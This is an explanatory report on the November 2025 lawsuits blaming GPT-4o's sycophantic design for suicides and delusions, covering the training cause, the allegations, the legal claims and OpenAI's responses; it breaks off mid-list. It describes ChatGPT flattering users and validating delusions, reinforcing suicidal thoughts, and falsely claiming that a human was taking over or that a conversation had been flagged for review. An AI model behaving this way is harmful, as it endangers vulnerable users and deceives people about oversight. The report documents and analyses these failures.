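# The November 2025 lawsuits blaming GPT-4o's sycophantic design for suicides and delusions

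## The seven lawsuits and the model they concern

On 6 November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, two legal groups, filed seven lawsuits in California state courts against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Four concern people who died by suicide. In the other three, the plaintiffs say that long exchanges with ChatGPT drew them into delusions. All seven blame the design of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. In announcing the suits, Tech Justice Law Project (2025) accused OpenAI of building the model to hold users' attention through flattery and false empathy, and of compressing months of safety testing into one week to beat a Google product to market. OpenAI called the situations "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings, as Ortutay reported in *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help* (2025).

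The defendants are Altman and three linked companies. Tech Justice Law Project's *Jacob Lee Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the amended complaint in one of the seven suits, explains the choice of defendants. OpenAI, Inc. is the nonprofit parent and publishes the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave. OpenAI OpCo, LLC built and sold ChatGPT, and OpenAI Holdings, LLC owns the underlying intellectual property. The lawyers are suing Altman personally because they allege that he brought forward GPT-4o's launch and bypassed safety steps to do it.

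The suits were filed in California because OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco and Altman lives in the state. None of the seven people at the centre of the suits lived there.

| Suit | Person | Age | Home | Harm alleged | County |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shamblin v. OpenAI | Zane Shamblin | 23 | Texas | Delusions, suicidal thoughts, death by suicide | Los Angeles |
| Lacey v. OpenAI | Amaurie Lacey | 17 | Georgia | Addiction, depression, death by suicide | San Francisco |
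| Enneking v. OpenAI | Joshua Enneking | 26 | Florida | Delusions, suicidal thoughts, death by suicide | San Francisco |
| Fox v. OpenAI | Joe Ceccanti | 48 | Oregon | Delusions, suicidal thoughts, death by suicide | Los Angeles |
| Irwin v. OpenAI | Jacob Irwin | 30 | Wisconsin | Delusions, suicidal thoughts, 63 days in psychiatric hospitals | San Francisco |
| Madden v. OpenAI | Hannah Madden | 32 | North Carolina | Delusions, suicidal thoughts | Los Angeles |
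| Brooks v. OpenAI | Allan Brooks | 48 | Ontario, Canada | Delusions; financial, reputational and emotional harm | Los Angeles |

Parents brought the Shamblin, Lacey and Enneking suits. Jennifer "Kate" Fox, Ceccanti's widow, brought the fourth of the death cases.

In a petition in the papers of the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the lawyers for Joshua Enneking's mother give his age as 32 in one place and 26 in another. Their announcement of the suits and Daily Citizen's *Florida Sues OpenAI for Causing Consumers to Harm Themselves, Others* both give 26. The 32 is probably a mistake, since it is Hannah Madden's age. Irwin's lawyers say he spent 63 days in hospital, but the admission and discharge dates they list add up to 57 at most.

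The plaintiffs call the delusions "AI-related delusional disorder", which is not an established diagnosis. According to Irwin's complaint, his psychiatrist diagnosed him with brief psychotic disorder, which is established, and added that AI and chatbot interactions had likely driven it.

### GPT-4o and how a model learns to flatter

GPT-4o is a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives. OpenAI released it on 13 May 2024. By the spring of 2025 it was the default model in ChatGPT, as VentureBeat noted in *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at that time.

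The plaintiffs' case centres on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user at the expense of truth or the user's own interests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, and adds that a sycophantic model may exploit the quirks of the people who rate its answers instead of giving better ones. The second point is the more relevant here because it attributes sycophancy to training.

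OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, posted on 2 May 2025, is the most detailed public account of how the company trained GPT-4o's manner. OpenAI starts with a base model that has learned only to continue text, then fine-tunes it on examples of ideal answers written by people and by other models. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers a prompt, OpenAI scores each answer on several "reward signals", and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on which signals OpenAI uses and how much weight each one has.

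In its simplest form the total reward is a weighted sum, R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, where each r is the score on one signal and each w its weight. In an invented example with two signals, accuracy and user approval, a user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. A frank answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, and a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If accuracy has a weight of 0.8 and approval 0.2, the frank answer gets the higher reward, 0.80 against 0.58. If the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, the flattering answer does, with 0.74 against 0.60. Training then makes flattery more likely across many thousands of prompts. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, if people tend, on average, to approve of answers that agree with them and their approval has too much weight in the sum.

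### The April 2025 update

Something similar happened to GPT-4o in the last week of April 2025. By then OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in under a year. The April update combined better use of user feedback, changes to how the model used memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tried it separately.

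OpenAI changed how it used feedback by adding a reward signal built from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. It had reason to think this useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But the company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI does not explain in the post what that primary signal measures. It suspects that user feedback amplified the shift, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI also said that memory, which stores details about a user, made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

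Before release, the updated model went through four kinds of check.

- Offline evaluations, in which OpenAI runs the model on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good, including those on behaviour. None of the tests that decided a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance and a model's mirroring of its user, but had not made their work part of the release process.
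- Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. They did include questions about suicide and health.
- In A/B tests, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those for the old one. These users seemed to like it.
- Expert testers, staff who spend long sessions talking to each new model, were the only ones to sense trouble. Some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its change in tone and style. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy as such, although OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o "for a while".

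The A/B result deserves less weight than it got. The test measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and the new reward signal had trained the model to earn those ratings, so the model would be expected to do well on them. OpenAI comes close to saying this in its own account when it concedes that the A/B tests lacked the right signals.

OpenAI released the update because its numbers were good, despite the unease of a few testers. The company has since written that this "was the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's words. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

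OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted late on 29 April, it said only that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model had drifted towards answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The developer Willison (2025) found this relatively thin. He much preferred the second, posted on 2 May, which he likened to a good post-mortem of a service outage. In it, OpenAI said that besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI connected this behaviour with mental health and emotional over-reliance, and acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year before.

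OpenAI also promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B test results were good. It would add sycophancy tests to the release process, offer some new versions to volunteers first, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

This is OpenAI's own account of its mistake. The company called its diagnosis an early assessment and published no measurements with it, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the shift came from the thumbs signal and how much from the other changes. But the account is candid about the decision to release, and the plaintiffs could obviously use it.

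It is harder to say how far the update explains the harms in the seven suits. The plaintiffs' lawyers say that all the deaths and injuries arose in or after April 2025, which is consistent with the update playing a part, but it was live for less than a week and much of what they describe came after the rollback. Irwin's messages to ChatGPT peaked on 21 and 22 May, when he sent 1,460 in 48 hours, more than three weeks after OpenAI had restored the older version. Enneking died in August, according to Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*. Irwin's lawyers call the rollback "purported" and say that it did nothing to reverse his decline. They also point to an enhanced memory feature, introduced in April 2025, that let ChatGPT carry more personal details from past conversations into new ones. OpenAI did not withdraw this feature along with the update.

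The commentary *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, written soon after the rollback, gives some outside support to the view that the problem extended beyond the week of the April update. It treats the reinforcement of users' delusions as an existing pattern that the update made much worse. If that is right, the update is better evidence of how GPT-4o could go wrong than of what went wrong for any one plaintiff, and the suits depend on the model's ordinary design. The update also complicates the lawyers' claim, made when they asked for the cases to be heard together, that all of them involve "the same version" of the product, because GPT-4o was a series of versions under one name.

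### From one suit to thirty-three

Before the seven suits, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), makes seven claims, including strict product liability (liability for a defective product without proof of carelessness), negligence and wrongful death. The November suits follow the same outline. They are also linked to Raine through the Tech Justice Law Project, which helped prepare and file it with the law firm Edelson PC and later left the case. The Raine case built on earlier suits against Character.AI, another chatbot company, which the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center first sued in October 2024.

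On 14 November 2025, eight days after filing, the seven plaintiffs asked for one judge to handle their cases and the Raines'. California allows this for complex cases in different courts that share important questions of fact or law. The judge manages the exchange of evidence and rules on motions for the whole group, though each case can still have its own trial. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that the product and the defendants were the same in every case, and estimated that preparing all eight would require sworn testimony from at least 20 OpenAI staff, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. They expected OpenAI to raise the same legal objections in each case, probably including First Amendment free-speech arguments. No product liability case over a chatbot had gone to trial, so different judges might easily have reached different answers.

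OpenAI supported the petition. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, the plaintiff in another suit against the company. Judge Stephen Murphy did not record anyone's reasons when he ruled, but the Raines may well have wanted to avoid delay, since their case was ten weeks older than the rest.

Murphy granted the petition on 3 February 2026. By then four more suits had joined the eight, so his order covered twelve: the original seven, Raine, First County Bank, DeCruise, Jacquez and Gray. He left out a thirteenth, Knowlton, because the court had no proof of proper notice. The plaintiffs had proposed the name "ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation", but the official name is *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, JCCP 5431. The order also halted all twelve cases until a trial judge took charge. Until then, nobody could file motions over evidence or pursue a demurrer, a California motion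 arguing that a complaint fails in law even if everything it alleges is true. The halt made OpenAI's pending motion to pause proceedings unnecessary.

The cases went to Judge Ethan Schulman of the San Francisco Superior Court. In August 2026 he approved a joint proposal for a plaintiffs' leadership team of four co-lead counsel, one liaison counsel and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). He warned the lawyers that he would restructure the team if they failed to cooperate. By then Microsoft was also a defendant in the coordinated litigation.

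The San Francisco Focal reported in *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) that the group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December 2026. The newest plaintiff it described is the father of a 15-year-old who died in April 2026, almost a year after the GPT-4o rollback. One of the main legal questions before Schulman is whether ChatGPT counts as a product.

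The state of Florida also sued OpenAI in 2026, and its attorney general, James Uthmeier, publicly named Joshua Enneking as one of the reasons. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight more states, including Arizona and West Virginia, announced separate but coordinated suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares these to the states' recently settled claims against Meta. None of the seven suits from November 2025 appears to have been settled or given a trial date yet.

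## The plaintiffs' case against GPT-4o's design

The plaintiffs argue that GPT-4o worked as OpenAI designed it to. They allege that the company wanted long and frequent conversations, gave the model features that produced them, and released it knowing that some users would become depressed, psychotic or suicidal. No court has tested these allegations. The Shamblin and Brooks complaints share long, nearly identical passages on design and testing, and differ mainly in what happened to the two men.

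### Zane Shamblin

Zane Shamblin began using ChatGPT in October 2023 for computer science coursework at Texas A&M University. In *Shamblin v. OpenAI* (2026), his parents' lawyers treat his early chats as a baseline. In November 2023, when he asked ChatGPT how it was going, it replied that it was just a computer program and had no feelings. In January 2024 he mentioned that he overthought things, and it encouraged him to see a therapist. Both exchanges came before OpenAI released GPT-4o. By the end of 2024 ChatGPT was greeting him in slang and drawing on details it had saved about him.

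He was anxious and depressed by then, and a doctor prescribed antidepressants. He finished a master's degree in May 2025 but had not applied for jobs, and he hid this from his family. In July he wrote that he had been using AI apps from 11 a.m. until 3 a.m. His parents blame ChatGPT for the decline. Their lawyers acknowledge that he used other AI products and had considered suicide once in high school.

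The parents allege that ChatGPT cut him off from them. When he described his panic at a phone call from his mother, ChatGPT attributed it to a long pattern of judgement at home, although the lawyers say his chat history contained no sign of one. On 2 June he told ChatGPT that he had been having suicidal thoughts for about two months. ChatGPT mentioned a crisis line twice in a conversation of almost four hours. It also assured him that it would always be there. Two days later he stopped answering his parents' calls.

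On 9 June he felt guilty for not contacting his mother on her birthday, and ChatGPT replied that he didn't owe anyone his presence. When his parents sent police to check on him on 17 June, ChatGPT called the visit "violating". A few days later he let a call from his father ring out, and ChatGPT called that a "power move". On 4 July it did offer to help him write a short message to his family. But he never called his parents back, and they last heard his voice on the day of the police visit.

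Also on 4 July, ChatGPT told him that a trained human was taking over the conversation. When he asked whether it could really do that, it replied that it couldn't, and that the message appeared automatically when a conversation became "real heavy". It then invited him to keep talking.

On the night of 24 July he told ChatGPT that he intended to end his life, and the conversation went on for more than four and a half hours. His parents' lawyers attached the transcript to their complaint and counted five declarations of love from ChatGPT, more than 60 uses of "bro" or a variant, and one reference to the crisis line. CNN's reporters read more than 70 pages of his messages and found that ChatGPT repeatedly reinforced his suicidal thoughts, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Encouraged Their Son's Suicide* (2025).

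When he said that he would miss his younger brother's graduation, ChatGPT replied that this was "just timing". The lawyers argue that the exchange shows he was still undecided and was trying to talk himself out of it. In his last 17 minutes he wrote eight times that he was about to act. By their count, ChatGPT encouraged him the first two times, promised the next five times that a human would join the conversation, though none did, and said goodbye the last time.

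The transcript is strong evidence of what ChatGPT wrote. Its false promise that a human would take over may be the hardest part to defend, because Shamblin had discovered three weeks earlier that the promise was false, and ChatGPT was still sending the same message on the night he died.

### Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks had no history of mental illness. He had founded a recruiting business, and from 2023 he used ChatGPT for emails, recipes and occasional complaints about life. In May 2025 he asked it to explain pi in simple terms. According to his lawyers in *Brooks v. OpenAI*, it gave an ordinary answer and offered to draw a diagram. Brooks then said that current mathematics seemed to him like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful".

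The conversation then turned to a theory that numbers "emerge" over time rather than being fixed. ChatGPT named it "chronoarithmics" and suggested that it might explain some of the deepest mysteries in mathematics. It also recommended a paid subscription, which Brooks bought. It soon reported successful simulations and claimed that the theory could break the encryption that protects global payments. It helped him write warnings to the US National Security Agency, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and other bodies, and advised him to call himself an independent security researcher on LinkedIn. When he heard nothing back, it told him at least one national security agency was probably watching him.

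Over four weeks, Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, including whether he sounded delusional and whether the whole thing was role play. ChatGPT reassured him each time. When his brother suspected mania, ChatGPT said his brother had not seen the whole process. His lawyers say he spent over 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days, more than 14 hours a day, and neglected his work, his family and his meals.

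These repeated questions are probably the strongest part of his case. OpenAI would find it hard to argue that he got the fantasy he wanted, since he kept asking for the truth.

He got it from Gemini, Google's chatbot, which put the chance that his discoveries were real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". The plaintiffs can use this to argue that a safer design was possible. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because Gemini was given a fresh description of the theory, without weeks of earlier conversation to stay consistent with.

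Brooks then confronted ChatGPT, which defended the theory at first but eventually conceded that it had reinforced a false narrative. When he asked it to report itself to OpenAI, ChatGPT falsely replied that it had flagged the conversation for human review as a "high-severity incident". OpenAI later confirmed that users cannot trigger a human review through ChatGPT. Brooks also emailed the company. After several automated replies, a support agent wrote that his experience showed "a critical failure in the safeguards" that OpenAI aims to build.

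His lawyers offer weaker evidence for their claim that OpenAI knew about his condition. Near the end, ChatGPT listed what he had been through, including skipped meals and calls to security agencies. But ChatGPT produced that list from the conversation itself, so it shows that the information was available to the software but doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI had seen it.

### The other five

Jacob Irwin's suit adds a medical opinion, since his psychiatrist linked his psychosis to chatbot use. Brooks's complaint cites no doctor who examined him.

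Amaurie Lacey, who was 17, is the only minor among the seven. Tech Justice Law Project's *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* blames his death on the same design features that the other suits cite, but his age also raises the question of whether OpenAI should have warned parents as well as users. The plaintiffs say the danger extends to adults, such as Joe Ceccanti and Joshua Enneking, and is greatest for people who are isolated, autistic, in crisis or prone to psychosis.

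Brooks's complaint seems to include some of Hannah Madden's allegations by mistake. A few passages refer to "Allan Madden" or use "her" for Brooks. They describe a woman who lost her job and apartment after ChatGPT advised her to quit work, take on debt and avoid the police. That fits Tech Justice Law Project's summary, which lists debt, damaged professional reputations and involuntary hospitalization among the harms to the three survivors.

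### The alleged defects

The plaintiffs identify five features of GPT-4o as defects and argue that they did most harm in combination.

The lawyers first argue that a sycophantic model, one trained to please, will confirm a user's false belief and make the user surer of it, creating what they call an "echo chamber of one". Their main example is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. They also quote a study in which people who talked to sycophantic models became less willing to repair conflicts with others and more convinced that they were right, yet trusted those models more. The lawyers attribute this study to OpenAI, apparently by mistake, since the quoted words match a paper by Stanford researchers.

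Persistent memory was on by default. The plaintiffs say it let ChatGPT tailor its replies to each person's values and interests until it seemed to understand them better than any human could. It could also bring a delusion back in every new chat. The complaints muddle this point by wrongly defining memory as a model's tendency to reproduce its training data. The Shamblins' lawyers add that GPT-4o could recall earlier signs of distress but had instructions to assume innocent intentions each time.

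The third alleged defect is the model's human-like manner. GPT-4o used phrases such as "I understand" and "I'm here for you". The lawyers say such language leads people to treat the software as a friend or therapist and to give up human company for it. They also say it hides the software's inability to understand the danger. The contrast between Shamblin's chats of 2023 and 2025 supports the claim that OpenAI chose this manner, because the company had already sold a version that sounded like a machine.

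Follow-up prompts, such as the offer to draw Brooks a diagram, kept conversations going. The plaintiffs say the risk of delusions appears to rise with the length of uninterrupted use, and they point to OpenAI's admission in August 2025 that its safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations. If both points are right, the prompts encouraged the long conversations in which GPT-4o was least safe.

Last, GPT-4o did not automatically end dangerous chats. The lawyers say that OpenAI could have built this feature, since ChatGPT already refused requests for song lyrics or the full text of a copyrighted book. Those refusals show that OpenAI could make the model decline a request, which isn't the same as ending a conversation. A delusion like Brooks's, which develops over hundreds of messages, is also harder to recognise than a single request for lyrics. The argument is stronger for Shamblin, who stated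 his intention outright.

The complaints use the psychiatric concept of aberrant salience to explain how these features could make someone ill. Aberrant salience is the mistaken feeling that neutral things are deeply significant, which researchers associate with disturbed dopamine signalling. The lawyers suggest that a chatbot that treats every idea as momentous could contribute to this process. The studies they cite for the mechanism mostly concern schizophrenia and people at high risk of psychosis, not chatbot users, and the complaints describe the chatbot link as "under-researched".

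### The rush to launch

The plaintiffs say OpenAI would have caught these problems if it had tested GPT-4o properly. They allege that Altman learned in spring 2024 that Google planned to present its new Gemini model on 14 May. OpenAI had scheduled GPT-4o for later in the year, but Altman moved the launch to 13 May, which, "according to reports", cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week. When safety staff asked for more time for red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, he allegedly overruled them in person.

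The plaintiffs support their case with several quotations from OpenAI's own people. One employee said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. The preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, admitted the process was "squeezed". Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, resigned the day after the launch. Jan Leike, who co-led research on controlling very powerful AI, left a few days later and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

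The lawyers also cite OpenAI's August 2025 system card, or safety report, for GPT-5. They infer from it that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single harmful requests, recording each answer without following up. GPT-4o scored 100 per cent for refusing to give self-harm instructions under this method. OpenAI tested GPT-5 with multi-turn conversations. If the inference is right, this is a more serious criticism than the one-week deadline, because more weeks of single-question tests would not have revealed what happened to Shamblin over four hours.

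In announcing the suits, Tech Justice Law Project said that OpenAI had ignored internal warnings that GPT-4o was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". The staff quoted in the Shamblin and Brooks complaints object instead to haste and to too little computing power for safety research, and two of the teams involved worked on catastrophic risks. Their quotations are evidence that the process was hurried, but they don't show that OpenAI knew of a danger to lonely users. Internal documents may yet reveal warnings about sycophancy before the launch. The quotations also concern the May 2024 model, which OpenAI updated several times before the events of 2025.

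### The rules on suicide and self-harm

The plaintiffs' lawyers also make allegations about the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models. In Brooks's complaint, they say only that OpenAI rushed it, while the Shamblins' lawyers describe two changes in detail.

The plaintiffs say that from July 2022 ChatGPT's guidelines required it to refuse content on self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI replaced the guidelines with the Model Spec, which told the model to give users "a space" to feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". On 12 February 2025, OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content, which still included copyrighted material, and put them under a heading about taking "extra care in risky situations".

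The lawyers call these rules contradictory because GPT-4o had to avoid encouraging self-harm, but also stay in the conversation, assume good intentions and not ask users what they meant. They acknowledge that the Model Spec allowed GPT-4o to suggest further support and provide crisis resources, but argue that the duty to keep talking overrode this.

The lawyers may overstate the old rule. They say OpenAI abandoned a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the rule they quote covered only content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. They also allege that internal data showed a sharp rise in mental health crises after the first change, but they plead this "on information and belief", which means they do not yet have proof.

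*Raine v. OpenAI* has its own amended complaint, filed by different lawyers, so any allegations the Raines make about the Model Spec cannot be attributed to all seven November plaintiffs. The Shamblins, however, allege the changes to the Model Spec in their own complaint.

### The legal claims

In their petition to the Superior Court of California, the lawyers set out the claims suit by suit.

| Claim | What the plaintiffs argue | Suits |
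|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, design defect | The design was unsafe, whether or not OpenAI was careless | All seven |
| Strict liability, failure to warn | OpenAI gave no adequate warning of dangers it knew of or could have known of | All seven |
| Negligent design | A reasonably careful company would have designed and tested GPT-4o differently | All seven |
| Negligent failure to warn | A reasonably careful company would have warned users | All seven |
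| Unfair competition | OpenAI's business practices were unlawful, unfair or deceptive | All seven |
| Wrongful death | Relatives should receive compensation for their own loss | The four death cases |
| Negligence per se, Penal Code section 401(a) | OpenAI broke the law against encouraging suicide | The four death cases |
| Negligence per se, Penal Code section 192(b) | OpenAI broke the law against involuntary manslaughter | Shamblin only |

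The petition also lists wrongful death for Madden and Irwin, which must be a mistake, as both are alive.

California has two tests for a design defect, and the plaintiffs say that GPT-4o fails both. The first asks whether a product is as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. The second weighs the dangers of the design against its benefits, and here the plaintiffs use the comparison with copyright refusals as evidence that OpenAI had a safer alternative. Both tests apply only if ChatGPT is a product. In *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), the law firm McGuireWoods calls such claims novel.

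The headlines about "assisted suicide" and "manslaughter" refer to the last two rows of the table, neither of which is a criminal charge. Negligence per se is a civil rule that presumes carelessness when a defendant broke a law meant to prevent the kind of harm that followed, so nobody can go to prison over it and the plaintiffs do not have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt.

Section 401(a) of the Penal Code applies to a person who "deliberately aids, advises, or encourages" a suicide, so the families must show something deliberate in how a company designed its software. Section 192(b) covers a killing through lack of "due caution and circumspection". It doesn't require a deliberate act, but the Shamblins must persuade a court that OpenAI killed their son even though he took his own life. They argue that ChatGPT overwhelmed his free will. Tech Justice Law Project's *Shamblin v.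 OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* names both the company and Altman when it describes the manslaughter allegation, but the complaint brings both Penal Code claims against the OpenAI companies alone.

In their unfair competition claim, the lawyers make the unusual argument that OpenAI practised psychology without a licence, which California forbids. They say ChatGPT did this by using open-ended questions and therapist-like empathy to change how people felt and behaved.

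The plaintiffs also argue preemptively that OpenAI's terms of use are invalid because the sign-up page mentioned them only in faint type above a large "Continue" button. The terms require arbitration, which would keep disputes out of court, and they limit the company's liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid.

### Damages and court orders sought

Brooks seeks damages for his economic losses and pain and suffering, along with punitive damages, a refund of his subscription fees, interest, and legal costs. His complaint does not specify an amount. The Shamblins seek punitive damages and damages for what their son suffered and lost before he died.

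Brooks also wants the court to order OpenAI to:

- change ChatGPT's design to reduce psychological dependency
- report to a user's emergency contact when the user expresses suicidal thoughts or delusional beliefs
- stop ChatGPT from giving false and misleading advice
- display clear warnings about dependency
- stop marketing ChatGPT as a productivity tool without safety disclosures
- submit to an independent audit every quarter
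- disclose its internal safety testing every year
- delete models and training data built from conversations that it obtained without proper safeguards
- keep auditable records of where its training data comes from.

This list does not include automatic termination of dangerous chats, although GPT-4o's lack of it is one of the main defects he alleges. Courthouse News reported that Stephanie Gray, who brought one of the later suits in the coordinated proceeding, asks for both automatic termination and fixed refusals on suicide and self-harm.

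Some of these orders would be much harder to carry out than others. OpenAI could add a warning quickly, but no developer can guarantee that a language model will never give false advice. The deletion order could be the most costly because it covers conversations with "other consumers" as well as Brooks, and extends to "derivatives". A court that granted it in full might have to decide whether later models trained on the same chats must also be deleted.

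## OpenAI's response, safeguards and legal defences

OpenAI has said very little in public about the seven people in the November suits. Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI faces 4 wrongful death lawsuits* quotes a longer version of the company's first statement, which it gave to CNN, saying that it had updated ChatGPT's default model in early October 2025 to recognise distress better, calm conversations down and guide people towards real-world help. The statement describes the model people were using by November, so it is no defence of GPT-4o as it was in the spring and summer, when most of the alleged harm took place.

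No answer or demurrer by OpenAI in any of the seven suits appears to be public, so the best guide to its position is the answer it filed in the Raine case on 25 November 2025. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), posted the same day, OpenAI said of the newer suits only that it was reviewing them. It argued that the Raines' complaint quoted "selective portions" of their son's chats, and said it had given the court the full transcripts under seal. An update in December added that the family wanted only part of them kept sealed.

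In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), posted in February, OpenAI asked the public to "reserve judgment" because first filings often leave out relevant circumstances. The request is fair, since a complaint contains only what one side selects, but it is weaker in the Shamblins' case because they attached the transcript of their son's last conversation to their complaint.

### OpenAI's answer in the Raine case

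OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. According to Insurance Journal (2025), OpenAI's lawyers say he told ChatGPT that his recurring suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. In the weeks before he died, he also wrote that he had asked people he trusted for help and that they had ignored him. The lawyers say ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

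OpenAI also blames Adam's "misuse" of the product. According to Gizmodo, which cites an NBC News report, he allegedly broke the rules by using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, using it for self-harm, and getting around its safety measures. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

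These defences would fit some of the seven cases much better than others. OpenAI could point to Shamblin's suicidal thoughts in high school, but Brooks had no history of mental illness and doesn't seem to have broken any rule by asking about pi. The rule about parental permission could apply only to Lacey.

The count of 100 referrals leaves out the rest of what ChatGPT wrote, and a referral does little good if the next reply undermines it. By Shamblin's parents' count, ChatGPT mentioned the crisis line only once in his last conversation with it.

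The misuse defence is also legally difficult because, in California, misuse defeats a product liability claim only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI's Model Spec included instructions for how GPT-4o should respond to users with suicidal thoughts, so the company expected such conversations. A jury could still reduce the damages if it found a user partly at fault, which may be the more realistic aim of this defence.

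OpenAI has made a related argument in a Florida suit over a mass shooting. It says it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument would be harder to make about Shamblin, who told ChatGPT what he intended to do and was himself the person at risk.

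### The safeguards since August 2025

OpenAI introduced most of its current safeguards after the Raines sued. On the day of their suit, it announced plans for parental controls and easier access to emergency contacts (Los Angeles Times, 2025). It also said it would not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

| Date | Safeguard | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | Break reminders | During a long session, a message suggests a break. The user can dismiss it and carry on. |
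| September 2025 | Routing | When a message suggests acute distress, ChatGPT passes it to a reasoning model, which works through the problem before replying, even if the user had chosen another model. |
| 29 September 2025 | Parental controls | A parent and a teenager link their accounts. The parent can set quiet hours, turn off memory and voice, and receive an alert if the teenager seems to be in acute distress. |
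| 3 October 2025 | New default model | OpenAI retrained GPT-5, GPT-4o's successor, to recognise distress and respond to it better. |
| 20 January 2026 | Age prediction | Software estimates whether a user is under 18 from signs such as the stated age, the age of the account and the usual hours of use. Probable minors get stricter settings, and adults can prove their age to remove them. |
| 13 February 2026 | Withdrawal of GPT-4o | Users can no longer select the model in ChatGPT. |
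| 27 February 2026 (announced) | Trusted contact | An adult names someone for ChatGPT to notify if the user may need support. |

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but brought it back for paying users within days because so many complained. It later withdrew the model for good, on the grounds that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day, so the withdrawal is not an admission that GPT-4o was unsafe. The complaints do support the plaintiffs' claim that people grew attached to the model, though most people who are attached to a product are not harmed by it.

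Some of the safeguards resemble what the plaintiffs want. Brooks asked for a system that reports to a user's emergency contact. The trusted contact feature is similar, but the user has to set it up, and Brooks was so sure of his discovery that he might never have done so. In the February update, OpenAI also described new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. These address the criticism that it had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions, but they came 21 months after GPT-4o's launch, and OpenAI gave no results with the announcement.

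None of the measures in the table automatically ends a dangerous conversation. A serious argument for OpenAI's choice is that a person in crisis may have nobody else to talk to at that moment, and a chatbot that goes silent could make things worse. But this argument depends on the chatbot replying well.

### The October 2025 figures

On 27 October 2025, ten days before the seven suits were filed, OpenAI published its main evidence that ChatGPT now replies better. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* dealt with psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. For each area, OpenAI wrote a guide to good and bad replies. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and other clinicians helped by writing model answers, advising on the guides and grading replies.

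OpenAI then measured the October model in several ways:

- In live conversations, it estimated that replies falling short of its guides had dropped by 65 per cent for psychosis and mania, 65 per cent for suicide and self-harm, and 80 per cent for emotional reliance. This is the source of the claimed improvement of "65 to 80 per cent".
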